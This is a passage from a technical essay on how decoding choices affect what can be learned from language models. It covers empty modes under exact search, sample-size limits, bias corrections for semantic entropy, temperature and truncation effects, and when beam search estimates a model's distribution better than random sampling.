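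Real datasets contain noise at far higher rates. *Making the Most of your Model* (Yoshida, 2024), a thesis that covers the same work in more detail, examines the German–English part of Europarl, a standard translation dataset drawn from the European Parliament. About 0.39% of its 1.9 million pairs match a German text with an empty English one. At that rate, the empty string is the most probable output for any sentence with more than about 256 equally good translations, and eight two-way choices of wording are enough to produce about that many. *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reports the same amplification for copied sentences. When Müller and Sennrich made about 10% of the training examples copies of the source, about half of the beam search outputs were copies.

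Eikema objects that models still produce empty modes even after researchers filter empty examples out of the training data, as Shi and colleagues did. The argument also relies on each input having many good outputs in the data, but real datasets usually contain one, and the model has to generalise to inputs it has never seen. Eikema suggests that a network does this by treating different contexts as similar and pooling what followed them in the training data. If the contexts aren't equivalent, pooling spreads probability over too many continuations, leaving less for each good output.

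Yoshida answers the filtering objection by pointing out that Europarl also contains truncated translations, such as a German clause about song lyrics translated only as "And". A model trained on sentences that stop after one word could reasonably give some probability to stopping before the first. This is itself a form of generalisation, so the two accounts are closer than they look. Shi and colleagues' results with separate end tokens favour generalisation as the source of the empty output's probability. The inequality applies whatever the source, because a small probability on one bad string can make it the most probable output when there are many good strings.

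Yoshida and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which noise corrupts the samples but not the mode. Their example starts with a uniform distribution over good 100-word stories and misspells each word with probability 1/10. A sample has ten misspellings on average, and only about 1 sample in 38,000 has none. (The paper gives this chance as 10^−100, but 0.9^100 is far larger.) The most probable outputs are still the stories without errors, because any particular misspelling makes a story at least nine times less probable. If a dataset has both kinds of noise, samples contain typos and the mode is junk.

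### Exact searches on language models

Yoshida and colleagues ran Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search on five models. LLaMA-7B is a general language model with seven billion parameters that Meta released in 2023, and Alpaca and Guanaco are versions of it that other researchers fine-tuned to follow instructions. Yoshida and colleagues gave all three the same 1,000 instructions. Another of the five, the story model, is a small GPT-2 that they fine-tuned to write the last sentence of five-sentence stories.

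| Model | Inputs | Empty modes | Average probability of the empty output, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English translation | 2,002 | 57.7% | about 100 |
| GPT-2, story endings | 1,571 | 28.7% | 400–500 |
| LLaMA-7B | 1,000 | 70.7% | 113 |
| Alpaca-7B | 1,000 | 16.0% | 18 |
| Guanaco-7B | 1,000 | 7.7% | 2.5 |

The empty output's probability is a poor guide to how often it is the mode. The story model gave the empty output at least four times the probability that the translation model did, but had half as many empty modes, presumably because a story ending is one short sentence with fewer good versions. Guanaco would produce an empty reply only about once in 400,000 draws, yet the empty reply was the mode for one prompt in thirteen. In the translation model, the mode was empty more often for longer source sentences, although the empty output's average probability did not rise with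 length. Longer sentences have more good translations, so each gets a smaller share of the probability.

Alpaca's results help distinguish the effect of length from the effect of having many good answers. Its mode for "Recite the Declaration of Independence." is the first 151 tokens of the preamble. Its mode for a request for a brief paragraph on the benefits of attending Arizona State University is empty, even though many good replies would be shorter than 151 tokens. If multiplying many token probabilities were enough to make the empty output the most probable, the mode for the recitation prompt should have been empty too. Alpaca and Guanaco had empty modes mostly for open-ended prompts, for which their samples varied widely. LLaMA's pattern was less clear, but most of the prompts for which it had a non-empty mode asked for a single fact.

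Yoshida and colleagues conclude that neither scale nor fine-tuning has fixed the problem. The claim about fine-tuning is too strong, since fine-tuning cut the rate of empty modes from 70.7% in LLaMA to 16.0% and 7.7% in Alpaca and Guanaco. Their comparison provides little evidence about scale, because the smaller models performed different tasks. Stopping immediately may also sometimes be correct in the web text LLaMA learned from, whereas Alpaca's and Guanaco's training examples always contain a reply. *Making the Most of your Model* accepts that the story model's empty modes are a model error, because the story data are much cleaner than translation data.

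The larger models also had bad modes that weren't empty:

- For 46 of the 1,000 prompts, Alpaca's mode was a placeholder tag for "no output". The tag appears 28 times in its 52,000 training examples, a rate of about 0.05%, but it was the mode for 4.6% of prompts. This is the most direct evidence that contamination of the training data can determine a mode.
- In a random selection of ten non-empty modes from each model, two of Guanaco's and four of LLaMA's repeated all or part of the prompt. Most of Alpaca's and Guanaco's other modes were good replies.
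- When Yoshida and colleagues blocked the empty output in LLaMA, 17.2% of the modes became a LaTeX command that closes a block of code.

### Modes at a fixed length

If noise and stray end tokens cause the problem, the most probable output should improve once the search excludes them. Yoshida and colleagues tested this by searching for the most probable output of an exact length, up to 12 tokens. For a Chinese headline reporting that bombs in Thai tourist areas killed four people, the most probable output overall is empty, with a log-probability of −7.91. The most probable four-token output is "Four people died", at −9.22, and the most probable twelve-token output is "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people.", at −9.60.

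They also randomly selected ten longer sentences with empty modes. The best 12-token translation was grammatical for eight of them, although 12 tokens is too short to convey their full content. For the story model, 30 randomly selected fixed-length modes were all grammatical, relevant and not repetitive. This matches Stahlberg and Byrne's finding that exact search gives good translations once the length is fixed. Yoshida and colleagues did not run the fixed-length search on the LLaMA models because it requires much more computation, and the LaTeX result suggests that those models would need more than a length constraint.

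A fluent mode can still mislead someone who wants to know what the model believes, because its content may depend on the chosen length. In one story, a girl called Kaylee goes to a farm with lots of beagle puppies and is allowed to choose one for her birthday. The most probable five-token ending is that Kaylee cried. In the most probable eight-token ending she picks a black lab, and in the most probable nine-token ending she picks a beagle. Comparing the probabilities of these endings is informative (the beagle ending is about twice as probable as the black lab ending), but any one ending alone is weak evidence of how the model expects the story to end.

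### Tasks with few acceptable answers

Some tasks have so few acceptable answers that the mode is usually a good one. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) compared translation with grammar correction, using the same Transformer architecture for both and no label smoothing. There are many ways to translate a sentence, but usually only a few ways to correct its grammar. For grammar correction, every beam wider than ten found the mode, and quality levelled off instead of falling. The mode had 40% of the probability on average. For translation, a beam of 500 missed the mode for more than 20% of sentences, and quality dropped sharply with large beams.

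The pattern also held within translation. Stahlberg and colleagues measured how much human translations of the same sentence differ, and compared this with the total probability of the model's 100 most probable outputs. The rank correlation was −0.53, so the model tended to spread its probability more widely for sentences that people translate in more varied ways.

Word inflection has even fewer acceptable answers. Given a word and a grammatical description, the model spells out the right form, such as "Brüder" for the genitive plural of the German "Bruder". Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, ran exact search on models for 90 languages. With a Transformer, the most probable output was never empty. With a neural version of the hidden Markov model, an older kind of sequence model, it was empty for 2.03% of inputs.

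If the paper's logarithms are natural, the Transformer gave the empty string a probability of about 0.14%, more than ten times its typical value in the translation model above. The empty string still wasn't the most probable output, since the best inflection had a probability of about 54%.

Forster and colleagues leave open whether translation models have empty modes because there are many right answers or because the models have too little training data for so hard a task. Their results show that a shortage of data can be enough to cause empty modes. For languages with fewer than 1,000 training examples, the hidden Markov model's mode was empty for 8.65% of inputs, and for Zarma, with 56 examples, it was empty for 81.25%. But a shortage of data does not easily explain why a single translation model spreads its probability more widely for sentences that people translate in more varied ways.

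These experiments support the rule that the mode is informative when few outputs are acceptable and misleading when many are. The rule applies to strings, so different wordings of the same answer count as separate outputs. The bridge question has one right year, but the mode is empty because that year has ten wordings. Asking for the year alone, in four digits, would make the mode far more useful. The most probable outputs are therefore easiest to trust for very short answers. Fadeeva and colleagues found that the advantage of beams over samples disappears at about seven tokens, which a later section examines.

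Anyone who can see a model's token probabilities can partly check this without an exact search. The probability of the empty output is the end token's probability at the first step. If this is higher than the probability of the most probable full answer in a beam, that answer is not the mode. A lower value doesn't prove that the answer is the mode, because the search could have missed a more probable output.

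### Models of 2025 and 2026

No one appears to have published an exact or near-exact search for the mode of any model released in 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown how often the newest models have empty modes.

Two developments since 2023 would change the answer in opposite directions. Training with reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability on fewer outputs, which should help full answers outrank the empty string. An early sign of this concentration appears in *Making the Most of your Model*, where Yoshida asked GPT-4 for a haiku twenty times in July 2023 and 17 of the replies contained "whispers". Long reasoning traces make it harder for full answers to outrank the empty string. Even if a model's tokens have an average log-probability of only −0.1, a trace of 1,000 tokens has a probability of about 4 × 10^−44. Unless the best trace is far more probable than that, it can be the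 mode only if the model makes every short junk output almost impossible.

The closest recent evidence comes from sharpening, which raises the probability of each complete output to a power α and rescales the results to sum to 1. As α grows, probability concentrates on the most probable output. On the bridge question, α = 4 would raise the probability of the empty output from 12% to 48%. Nevertheless, *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) reported that sampling from an approximately sharpened distribution made base models reason about as well as versions trained with reinforcement learning.

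Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that power samplers do not reach the sharpened distribution with realistic amounts of compute. In one run, 64 parallel outputs ended up with only six distinct beginnings among them. A simple procedure that repeatedly kept the most probable partial outputs gave much the same gains. The researchers then fine-tuned two 2024 models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, to match the sharpened distribution at α = 4 much more closely. The gains were noisy, and sharpening beat ordinary low-temperature sampling only where the model was already fairly well suited to the task. Getting closer to the mode did not reliably produce better answers, even on mathematics problems with one correct result.

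Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, tested beam search on reasoning questions with three seven-billion-parameter models. When the search ranked partial outputs by the model's own probabilities, it gave no benefit at any width they tried. They attribute this to noise in the scores, since the more candidates a search compares, the more likely it is that the top one ranks first because of an error in its favor.

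## How faithful is a handful of random samples?

Ancestral sampling avoids the problem with the mode, because the share of samples that give a certain answer is an unbiased estimate of the model's belief in that answer. Unbiased means that the estimate is correct on average over many sets of samples, but a tester usually has only one set of about ten.

On the bridge question, 1932 appears four to eight times in about 90% of ten-sample sets, so a belief of 60% can look like one of 40% or 80%. The most common answer is 1932 in 82% of sets. It ties for first in 8% and is less common than another answer in the remaining 10%.

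### Missed answers

If an answer has probability p, the chance that n independent samples all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Ten samples have a 28% chance of missing the bridge example's empty output, and they would have an 82% chance of missing an answer with probability 2%.

| Probability of the answer | Missed by 10 samples | Missed by 50 | Missed by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 28% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
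| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |

It takes 149 random samples to have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, an answer to which the model gives 2% probability. Missing that answer hardly affects the estimate for the leading answer, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether the model gives an answer any weight at all.

The same formula limits what we can conclude when samples agree. If all ten samples give the same answer, the model could still have 26% of its probability on other answers, because ten samples would then all agree about 5% of the time. By the same 5% standard, a model that gives a hundred identical answers could still have 3% of its probability on others.

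### Why sampled entropy is too low

The simplest way to estimate semantic entropy is to put the sample frequencies into the formula in place of the true probabilities. The result is too low on average. A single sample always gives an entropy of zero, whatever the model's distribution, and n samples can never give more than ln n, which is 2.30 nats for ten. A standard approximation for the average error with K classes is

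bias ≈ −(K − 1) / (2n)

For the bridge question, the approximation gives −0.10 nats. The exact average over all possible sets of ten is 0.80 nats, 0.12 below the true value of 0.92, so the approximation is close. It becomes unreliable when there are many classes that ten samples are likely to miss.

Most of the error in the entropy estimate comes from outcomes that never appear in the sample. Bastos and Montalvão (2025), in *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation*, simulated 1,000 draws from a distribution with 1,000 possible outcomes and an entropy of 4.37 nats. Only 141 outcomes appeared. The other 859 had less than 5% of the total probability but caused most of the shortfall in the estimate. Because −p ln p rises steeply near zero, many rare outcomes together add far more entropy than their total probability suggests.

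Knowing the exact probability of each sampled output doesn't correct the underestimate. The original method for semantic entropy uses those probabilities but rescales them to add up to one, which removes the information about how much probability the sample missed. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that this method's estimates were too low by almost the same amount as those from the version that only counts answers.

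### Corrections for unseen answers

The oldest correction, Miller–Madow, adds (K − 1) / (2n) to the entropy estimate, where K is the number of classes in the sample and n is the sample size. It does not account for classes missing from the sample.

Later corrections first estimate the missing mass, the total probability of the unseen classes. The Good–Turing estimate is the share of samples whose class appears exactly once. If many classes have appeared only once, there are probably others that have not appeared yet. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953, after working with Alan Turing. On the bridge question, ten samples leave 4.4% of the probability unseen on average, and the Good–Turing estimate averages 5.3%.

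The Chao–Shen estimator, which comes from ecology, uses this to correct the entropy. If f is the frequency of a class in the sample and C is one minus the estimated missing mass, then

H = −Σ C f ln(C f) / [1 − (1 − C f)ⁿ]

Multiplying by C shrinks the observed frequencies to leave some probability for the unseen classes. The denominator is the chance that a class of that probability appears in the sample at least once. Dividing by it gives extra weight to rare classes that did appear, to account for similar ones that did not.

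McCabe, Melamed and colleagues changed how the formula estimates C. They divide the number of classes in the sample by an estimate of the total number, which they call the semantic alphabet size. They take the larger of two estimates of that total, one from Good–Turing and the other a "soft" count based on a second model's scores for how strongly each answer implies the others. This method treats the fraction of classes seen as if it were the fraction of probability seen. The two can differ, as in a sample of the bridge answers without the empty output, which contains two thirds of the classes but 88% of the probability.

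They tested this hybrid estimator on five instruction-trained models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters and four sets of questions. HotpotQA and SQuAD 2.0 have one correct answer per question, and BioASQ has up to 15. POTATO, which they built for the study, has 131 questions with several correct answers, such as naming a continent. They drew ten samples at temperature 1 and compared each estimate with the entropy from a hundred samples. The table gives the range of mean squared errors across the five models.

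| Questions | Uncorrected | Chao–Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.09–0.68 | 0.08–0.56 | 0.06–0.45 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.18–1.43 | 0.15–0.91 | 0.12–0.75 |
| POTATO | 0.35–1.91 | 0.29–1.58 | 0.24–0.73 |
| BioASQ | 1.64–2.04 | 0.96–1.31 | 0.69–0.83 |

The hybrid had the lowest error for every model and question set, but it was still far from exact. On BioASQ, its error of 0.69 to 0.83 means the estimate was typically off by 0.8 to 0.9 nats, if the logarithms are natural. The reference value is probably also a little low, since a belief with 1% probability will be absent from a hundred samples more than a third of the time. McCabe and colleagues justify the reference value by showing that additional samples added little new information well before the hundredth.

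McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, replaced the Good–Turing step. Before anyone draws a sample, the expected missing mass is

E[M] = Σ p (1 − p)ⁿ, over all classes

because each class adds its probability times the chance that n samples miss it. SENECA looks for a missing mass m that agrees with this formula:

1. Guess m, and estimate how many classes are unseen.
2. Multiply the observed frequencies by 1 − m, and divide m equally among the unseen classes.
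3. Put these probabilities into the formula to get an expected missing mass.
4. Adjust m until the result equals the guess, then use 1 − m as C in the Chao–Shen formula.

The simulations took ten draws from each of 72 distributions, 1,000 times over. The distributions came from eight families and had 2 to 50 classes each. When all classes were equally likely and there were 20 or more, the typical error was 1.39 nats without correction, 0.73 with Chao–Shen and 0.49 with SENECA. With ten classes or fewer, the errors were 0.33, 0.26 and 0.25. SENECA had the lowest error in all eight families when there were more classes than samples, but another estimator did better in several families when there were fewer classes than samples.

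The bridge question has only three classes, so it shows what these corrections do when there is little to correct. The true entropy is 0.92 nats. The table's SENECA values are based on an assumption of one unseen class.

| Ten samples (1932, 1934, empty) | Uncorrected | Miller–Madow | Chao–Shen | SENECA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
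| 7, 3, 0 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The two missing-mass corrections overshoot when all three classes are present. They barely help when the empty output is absent, because no class then appears just once, so there is no sign that anything is missing. They reduce the average error over many questions, but a tester can't use them to tell whether one particular set of ten has missed something. McCabe and Huang note that no estimator of entropy is unbiased in general.

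### Mistakes in grouping

All these estimates assume that the samples have been sorted into the right meaning classes. If the grouping method wrongly merged 1932 with 1934, the semantic entropy of the bridge answers would fall from 0.92 to 0.37. If it split the 1932 wordings into two groups of five, the entropy would rise to 1.33. Drawing more samples doesn't reduce these errors.

McCabe and colleagues had a person sort 100 answers to each POTATO question by meaning. For questions whose answers differed in meaning, the implication test they used agreed with the person on 85% of pairs. For questions whose answers all meant the same thing, it agreed on 89% and wrongly separated the other 11%. These errors raise the entropy estimate, counteracting the downward bias from small samples. McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that the final estimate could therefore be too high.

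The choice of grouping method can matter even more. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) drew ten samples for each of 790 questions about common misconceptions. All ten answers fell into one group for 40% of questions when answers had to share enough pairs of adjacent words, and for 79% when they had to have similar embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). Two embedding models with the same similarity threshold gave 78% and 92%. A claim that a model has "only one answer" to most questions may therefore depend mainly on the grouping method.

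### Sharpening tokens and sharpening outputs

So far the samples have come from the model's unaltered probabilities, but many testers use a lower temperature. An earlier section showed that sharpening each token's probabilities can move the answers in a different direction from sharpening the probabilities of whole outputs, because the probabilities are rescaled at each token.

Suppose a meaning class has total probability P, divided equally among N wordings. Squaring the probability of each complete output gives the class a weight of

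N × (P / N)² = P² / N

so a class loses weight in proportion to its number of wordings. On the bridge question the weights are 0.36 / 10 for 1932, 0.0784 / 4 for 1934 and 0.0144 for the empty output, which rescale to the shares in the table below.

Temperature 0.5 also squares probabilities, but it rescales them at every step. After "1932", each of the ten next tokens has probability 0.1. Squaring turns each into 0.01, and dividing by their sum, 0.1, brings each back to 0.1. The division by N disappears, so the class weights are P². More generally, Zenn and Geiping state that no token-level temperature reproduces sharpening of whole outputs unless the rescaling factor is the same after every possible beginning. Here it differs, because the squared probabilities sum to 0.1 after "1932" and 0.25 after "1934".

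| Sampling method | 1932 | 1934 | Empty | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Squaring at each token | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| Squaring each complete output | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 1.02 |
| Top-p at 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Top-p at 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Squaring the complete outputs makes the distribution over strings more concentrated, yet it makes the model look less certain about the year.

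A low temperature preserves the order of the answers here only because the model writes the year first. Suppose instead that it starts with one of four opening phrases. One has probability 0.4 and always leads to 1934, while the other three have probability 0.2 each and always lead to 1932. The model still gives 1932 a probability of 0.60, but at temperature 0.5 the weights are 0.16 for 1934 and 3 × 0.04 for 1932, so 1934 becomes the more likely answer, at 57%. Reasoning models write a long trace before the answer, so this kind of reversal could arise at many points.

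### Answers that truncation deletes

Temperature makes some answers rarer but leaves every answer possible. Top-k and top-p set the probability of some tokens to zero, so any answer that can only begin with one of those tokens can never be sampled. With top-p at 0.5, the bridge model appears to give 1932 a probability of 1, and even a million samples would not contain 1934. The corrections for unseen classes don't help, because they estimate only what the sample missed by chance, not what the decoder excluded.

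Mild settings can also remove much of the probability when outputs are long. Top-p at 0.99 removes at most 1% of the probability at each step, but over 100 tokens the surviving outputs could hold as little as 37% of the original probability. Much of the lost probability will be on odd phrasings. How much is on distinct answers depends on where in the output the answers diverge.

Truncation can keep one improbable token from spoiling an answer, but *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) found that it helps only some models at some temperatures. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six of thirteen models lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. The other seven were more robust and lost at most 10. Every truncation method improved the accuracy of the six fragile models at 1.3, but none improved that of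 the robust models at 0.7 or 1.0. A tester who samples a robust model at temperature 1 therefore has little to gain from truncation.

### How much the settings change uncertainty estimates

Low temperatures make models look more certain than they are. In Liu's experiment, all the sampled answers fell into one group for 62% of questions at temperature 0.3, 40% at 1.0 and 38% at 1.5. For about a fifth of the questions, the apparent certainty at 0.3 therefore came from the low temperature. The small drop from 1.0 to 1.5 suggests that the model does concentrate on one answer for many of the rest, at least under Liu's grouping method.

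Researchers more often measure how useful an uncertainty estimate is than how well it matches the model's distribution. A common measure of usefulness is AUROC, the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one. Guessing gives 0.5. In *Inv-Entropy* (2025), the AUROC of semantic entropy for GPT-3.5-Turbo on trivia questions rose from 0.58 at temperature 0.3 to 0.70 at 1.0 and 0.73 at 1.4. The margins of error are about 0.05, so only the improvement over temperature 0.3 is clear. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026), which tested models on questions about images, also got its best results at temperatures of 0.8 to 1.0, and found little benefit from more than about 15 samples.

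*Mind the Gap* (2025) found smaller effects when it compared temperature 0.6, with top-p at 0.9, against temperature 1.0 on clinical questions. Semantic entropy worked about equally well under both settings, except that the calibration and accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-70B, a reasoning model, got worse at 1.0. These results don't show that the two settings represent the model's beliefs in the same way, because changing the settings can shift all the entropies while barely changing how the questions rank by uncertainty. A better AUROC at 1.4 also doesn't make that temperature more faithful, since only temperature 1 leaves the probabilities unaltered.

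Scores computed from a single output also depend on the decoder. Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025), in *Decoding Uncertainty*, measured the average entropy of the next-token probabilities along each output. For one version of Llama 3 on trivia questions, this entropy was 0.80 with greedy search and 0.52 with beam search.

Mixing temperatures causes a less obvious error. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) notes that vLLM and OpenAI's interface typically return log-probabilities for temperature 1, whatever temperature the user sampled at. Averaging these over samples drawn at another temperature doesn't give the entropy of either distribution. For the bridge question sampled at temperature 0.5, the result would be 2.76 nats, higher than the entropy of both the model's own distribution over strings (2.69) and the sharpened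 distribution (2.67).

### What commercial interfaces let a tester control

People who run a model themselves can choose every setting, but users of hosted models have less and less choice. Anthropic has extended the limits on its Fable models, described earlier, to a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October. According to the *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request to Haiku 5.5 can fail if it sets temperature, top-p or top-k. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts non-default values.

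OpenAI's rules also vary by model. Its technical reference page *Create chat completion* warns that support for settings differs, particularly for newer reasoning models. Users on the company's forum have compiled the details by trial and error. A table in the thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix* indicates that reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, although GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when its reasoning is off. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities, but one user still got some from GPT-5.1.

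A locked temperature of 1 suits a tester who wants ancestral samples, and discarding each reasoning trace leaves a fair draw from the distribution over final answers. But the tester has to trust that the provider applies no truncation. Anthropic also now watermarks text from several models, including Claude Opus 4.7, and many text watermarks work by altering the random choice of tokens. If this one does, repeated samples may not be independent, and the formulas above would overstate how much ten samples reveal.

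## When does beam search estimate the distribution better than sampling?

Random samples give an estimate of the model's distribution that is right on average but varies from run to run. Beam search gives the same estimate every time, and its error comes entirely from the outputs it leaves out, so it should do better than sampling when it leaves out little. Fadeeva and colleagues worked out how little it must leave out, and compared the two methods on questions with short answers.

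### Duplicate samples

When a model is fairly sure of a short answer, many of its samples are identical. Fadeeva and colleagues used the base version of Gemma 3 4B, which is not trained to follow instructions, to draw ten samples for each of 2,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. About 30–50% of the samples repeated an earlier one when answers were two to four tokens long, compared with about 17% when they were eight tokens or longer.

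Repeats in a set of samples are useful because their frequency indicates probability. Seven identical answers out of ten suggest a probability of about 0.7. But anyone who can see the token probabilities can compute an output's exact probability after seeing it once, so drawing it again adds no information. Beam search keeps different token sequences instead of repeats, so it reaches less probable answers.

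In one example, the model had to name the actor who plays Charlie in the *Santa Clause* films. Seven of ten samples were "Tim Allen", who plays Charlie's father. The ten beam outputs included the right answer, Eric Lloyd, to which the model gave a probability of 0.004. Ten samples would miss an answer that unlikely 96% of the time.

Beam search can still return several answers with the same meaning. For a question about which currency Cyprus uses, five of the ten beam outputs were forms of "euro" that differed only in capitalization or a final "s".

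### Comparing the two errors

The simplest measure that Fadeeva and colleagues use is dissimilarity, which is how much the model's outputs disagree on average with one particular answer:

U = Σ p(y | x) d(y), over all outputs y

Here d(y) is 0 if y fully agrees with the answer given and 1 if it fully disagrees. In the experiments, a small model trained to recognise implication assigns values between 0 and 1. If every output either fully agrees or fully disagrees, U is one minus the model's belief in the answer.

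With M random samples, the estimate of U is the plain average of d. With a beam of M outputs, it is a weighted average, in which each output's weight is its probability divided by the covered mass m. The comparison of the two estimates takes four steps:

1. The sampling estimate has no bias. Its mean squared error is σ²/M, where σ² is the variance of d for a single random output.
2. Let μ₁ be the average disagreement among outputs in the beam, and μ₂ the average among all the others. Then U = m μ₁ + (1 − m) μ₂.
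3. The beam estimate is μ₁, so it misses U by (1 − m)(μ₁ − μ₂). It has no variance.
4. The beam is therefore more accurate than the typical set of samples whenever

(1 − m) |μ₁ − μ₂| < σ / √M

The left side is small if the beam leaves out little probability, or if the outputs it leaves out disagree roughly as often as those it contains. For example, a beam that covers half the probability is still accurate if the other half has the same mix of answers.

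Nobody can check this condition directly, because μ₂ and σ depend on outputs outside the beam. Fadeeva and colleagues therefore derive a second condition that uses only the covered mass m and the number of candidates M: m > 1 − 1/(2√M). For ten candidates, the threshold is 0.842.

This second condition does not follow from the first. The derivation replaces σ with its largest possible value, 1/2, but a guarantee needs a value that σ cannot fall below. Suppose a beam of ten outputs covers 0.85 of the probability, every output in it agrees with the answer, and every output outside it disagrees. The true disagreement is 0.15 and the beam's estimate is 0, so its error is 0.15. The typical error with ten samples is 0.11, so sampling is more accurate even though the covered probability is above 0.842.

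A valid threshold comes from a lower bound on the variance. The difference between the two groups of outputs alone contributes m(1 − m)(μ₁ − μ₂)² to σ², so σ² is at least that large. Putting this into the first condition gives

m > M / (M + 1)

The threshold is then 0.909 for ten candidates and 0.833 for five. No lower threshold works for every distribution, because the bound is exact when all outputs in the beam agree and all others disagree.

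Fadeeva and colleagues report that 22.7% of the TriviaQA questions had a covered mass above 0.842. The share was 40.9% for answers of at most two tokens and 2.2% for answers of six or more. Since the valid threshold is higher, the beam is guaranteed to be more accurate for at most 22.7% of the questions. For the rest, the covered mass alone is not enough to tell which method is better.

### Two cases with five candidates

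Suppose the answer given in the bridge example is 1932, the output of greedy search. The model puts 0.40 of its probability on other outputs, but a beam of five contains only those outputs, so its estimate of the disagreement is 1.00.

In a contrasting example, a question has five distinct answers with probabilities of 0.80, 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, and rarer answers share the remaining 0.02. If the model gives its top answer, the true disagreement is 0.20, and the beam's estimate is 0.18 / 0.98, or about 0.184.

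| | Bridge question | Five distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Covered mass | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| True disagreement | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Beam estimate | 1.00 | 0.184 |
| Error of the beam | 0.60 | 0.016 |
| Typical error of five samples | 0.22 | 0.18 |

Sampling does about equally well in both cases. With five samples, the estimate can only be a multiple of 0.2. In the second case, all five match the top answer a third of the time, which makes the model look certain. The beam's error is less than a tenth of the sampling error in the second case, but almost three times as large in the first.

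Widening the beam on the bridge question brings in "1932" wordings. With ten candidates, the beam's estimate is off by 0.17, while sampling is typically off by 0.15. With eleven, the beam is off by 0.13, which is slightly better than sampling. Its covered mass is then 0.76, so a beam can be more accurate than sampling even when its covered mass is far below the 0.917 that would guarantee it.

### Results on real questions

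Fadeeva and colleagues tested base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 8B on six sets of questions, two of them multiple-choice. Answers were at most 20 tokens long, and each question had ten candidates.

The main score measures how well an uncertainty estimate identifies bad answers. Suppose we discard the model's answers from most to least uncertain and track the average quality of those that remain. The score is 0 if this works no better than discarding answers at random, and 1 if it works as well as discarding the worst answers first. Another model judges quality by comparing each answer with a reference.

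| Model | Dissimilarity from samples | Dissimilarity from beams |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.505 | 0.543 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-trained | 0.379 | 0.417 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 0.630 | 0.650 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-trained | 0.206 | 0.252 |
| Qwen 3 8B, base | 0.477 | 0.478 |
| Qwen 3 8B, instruction-trained | 0.327 | 0.355 |

These are averages over the six question sets, with margins of error of about 0.02 to 0.07. Many of the gains are no larger than the margins, but when Fadeeva and colleagues tried five uncertainty measures on each of the six models, beam search raised 29 of the 30 averages and left the other unchanged to three decimal places.

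Results were less uniform on individual question sets, with Dissimilarity scoring higher with beams in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and question set. The largest loss was on TriviaQA with the instruction-trained Gemma, where the score fell from 0.549 with sampling to 0.413 with beams. The paper does not explain this drop, although TriviaQA's short answers ought to favour beams.

Using beams instead of samples also raised the average score of semantic entropy for the base Gemma model from 0.401 to 0.472, but some of the gain may come from a change in the formula. With samples, the paper's formula averages −ln of each class's share, counting every class equally. With beams, it weights each class by its probability, as the standard definition does.

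The advantage of beams over samples shrank as answers got longer. On TriviaQA and CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, beams clearly beat samples for the shortest answers, but the gap was negligible for answers of about seven tokens or more. Longer answers have more possible wordings, so ten outputs cover less of the probability. In the earlier translation example, the ten most probable outputs covered only 0.03% of it.

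Beam search's coverage is much worse for models that reason before they answer. Any one reasoning trace has a tiny probability, so a beam over complete outputs would cover almost none of the distribution. A tester could fix one trace and run beam search on the final answer alone, but this would estimate the distribution of answers given that trace, not the model's overall distribution over answers.

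Beam search did worse than greedy search when Hashimoto and colleagues used it to produce the answer rather than the alternatives to compare it with. They measured confidence by the answer's log-probability and tested three models trained on human preferences on trivia questions, summarisation, translation and programming. On a similar score, multiplied by 100, greedy search averaged 21.0, 23.6 and 30.5 for the three models, and beam search averaged 18.7, 14.0 and 26.5. On trivia alone, beam search scored slightly higher for two of the three.

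Contrastive search, which favours probable tokens but penalises those that resemble the text so far, had the best average for all three models, by less than one point each. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that it helps by reducing repetition, a known cause of overconfidence. They also found that beam search did better in more cases on a version of Llama 3 8B without preference training. They suggest that preference training can make token probabilities overconfident, so beam search finds poor outputs to which the model assigns high probability.

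### Predicting bad answers is a different task

Like AUROC, these scores measure how well an estimate predicts which answers are bad, not how closely it matches the model's distribution. A model can assign high probability to a wrong answer, and a perfectly accurate estimate of its distribution would then rank that answer as safe.

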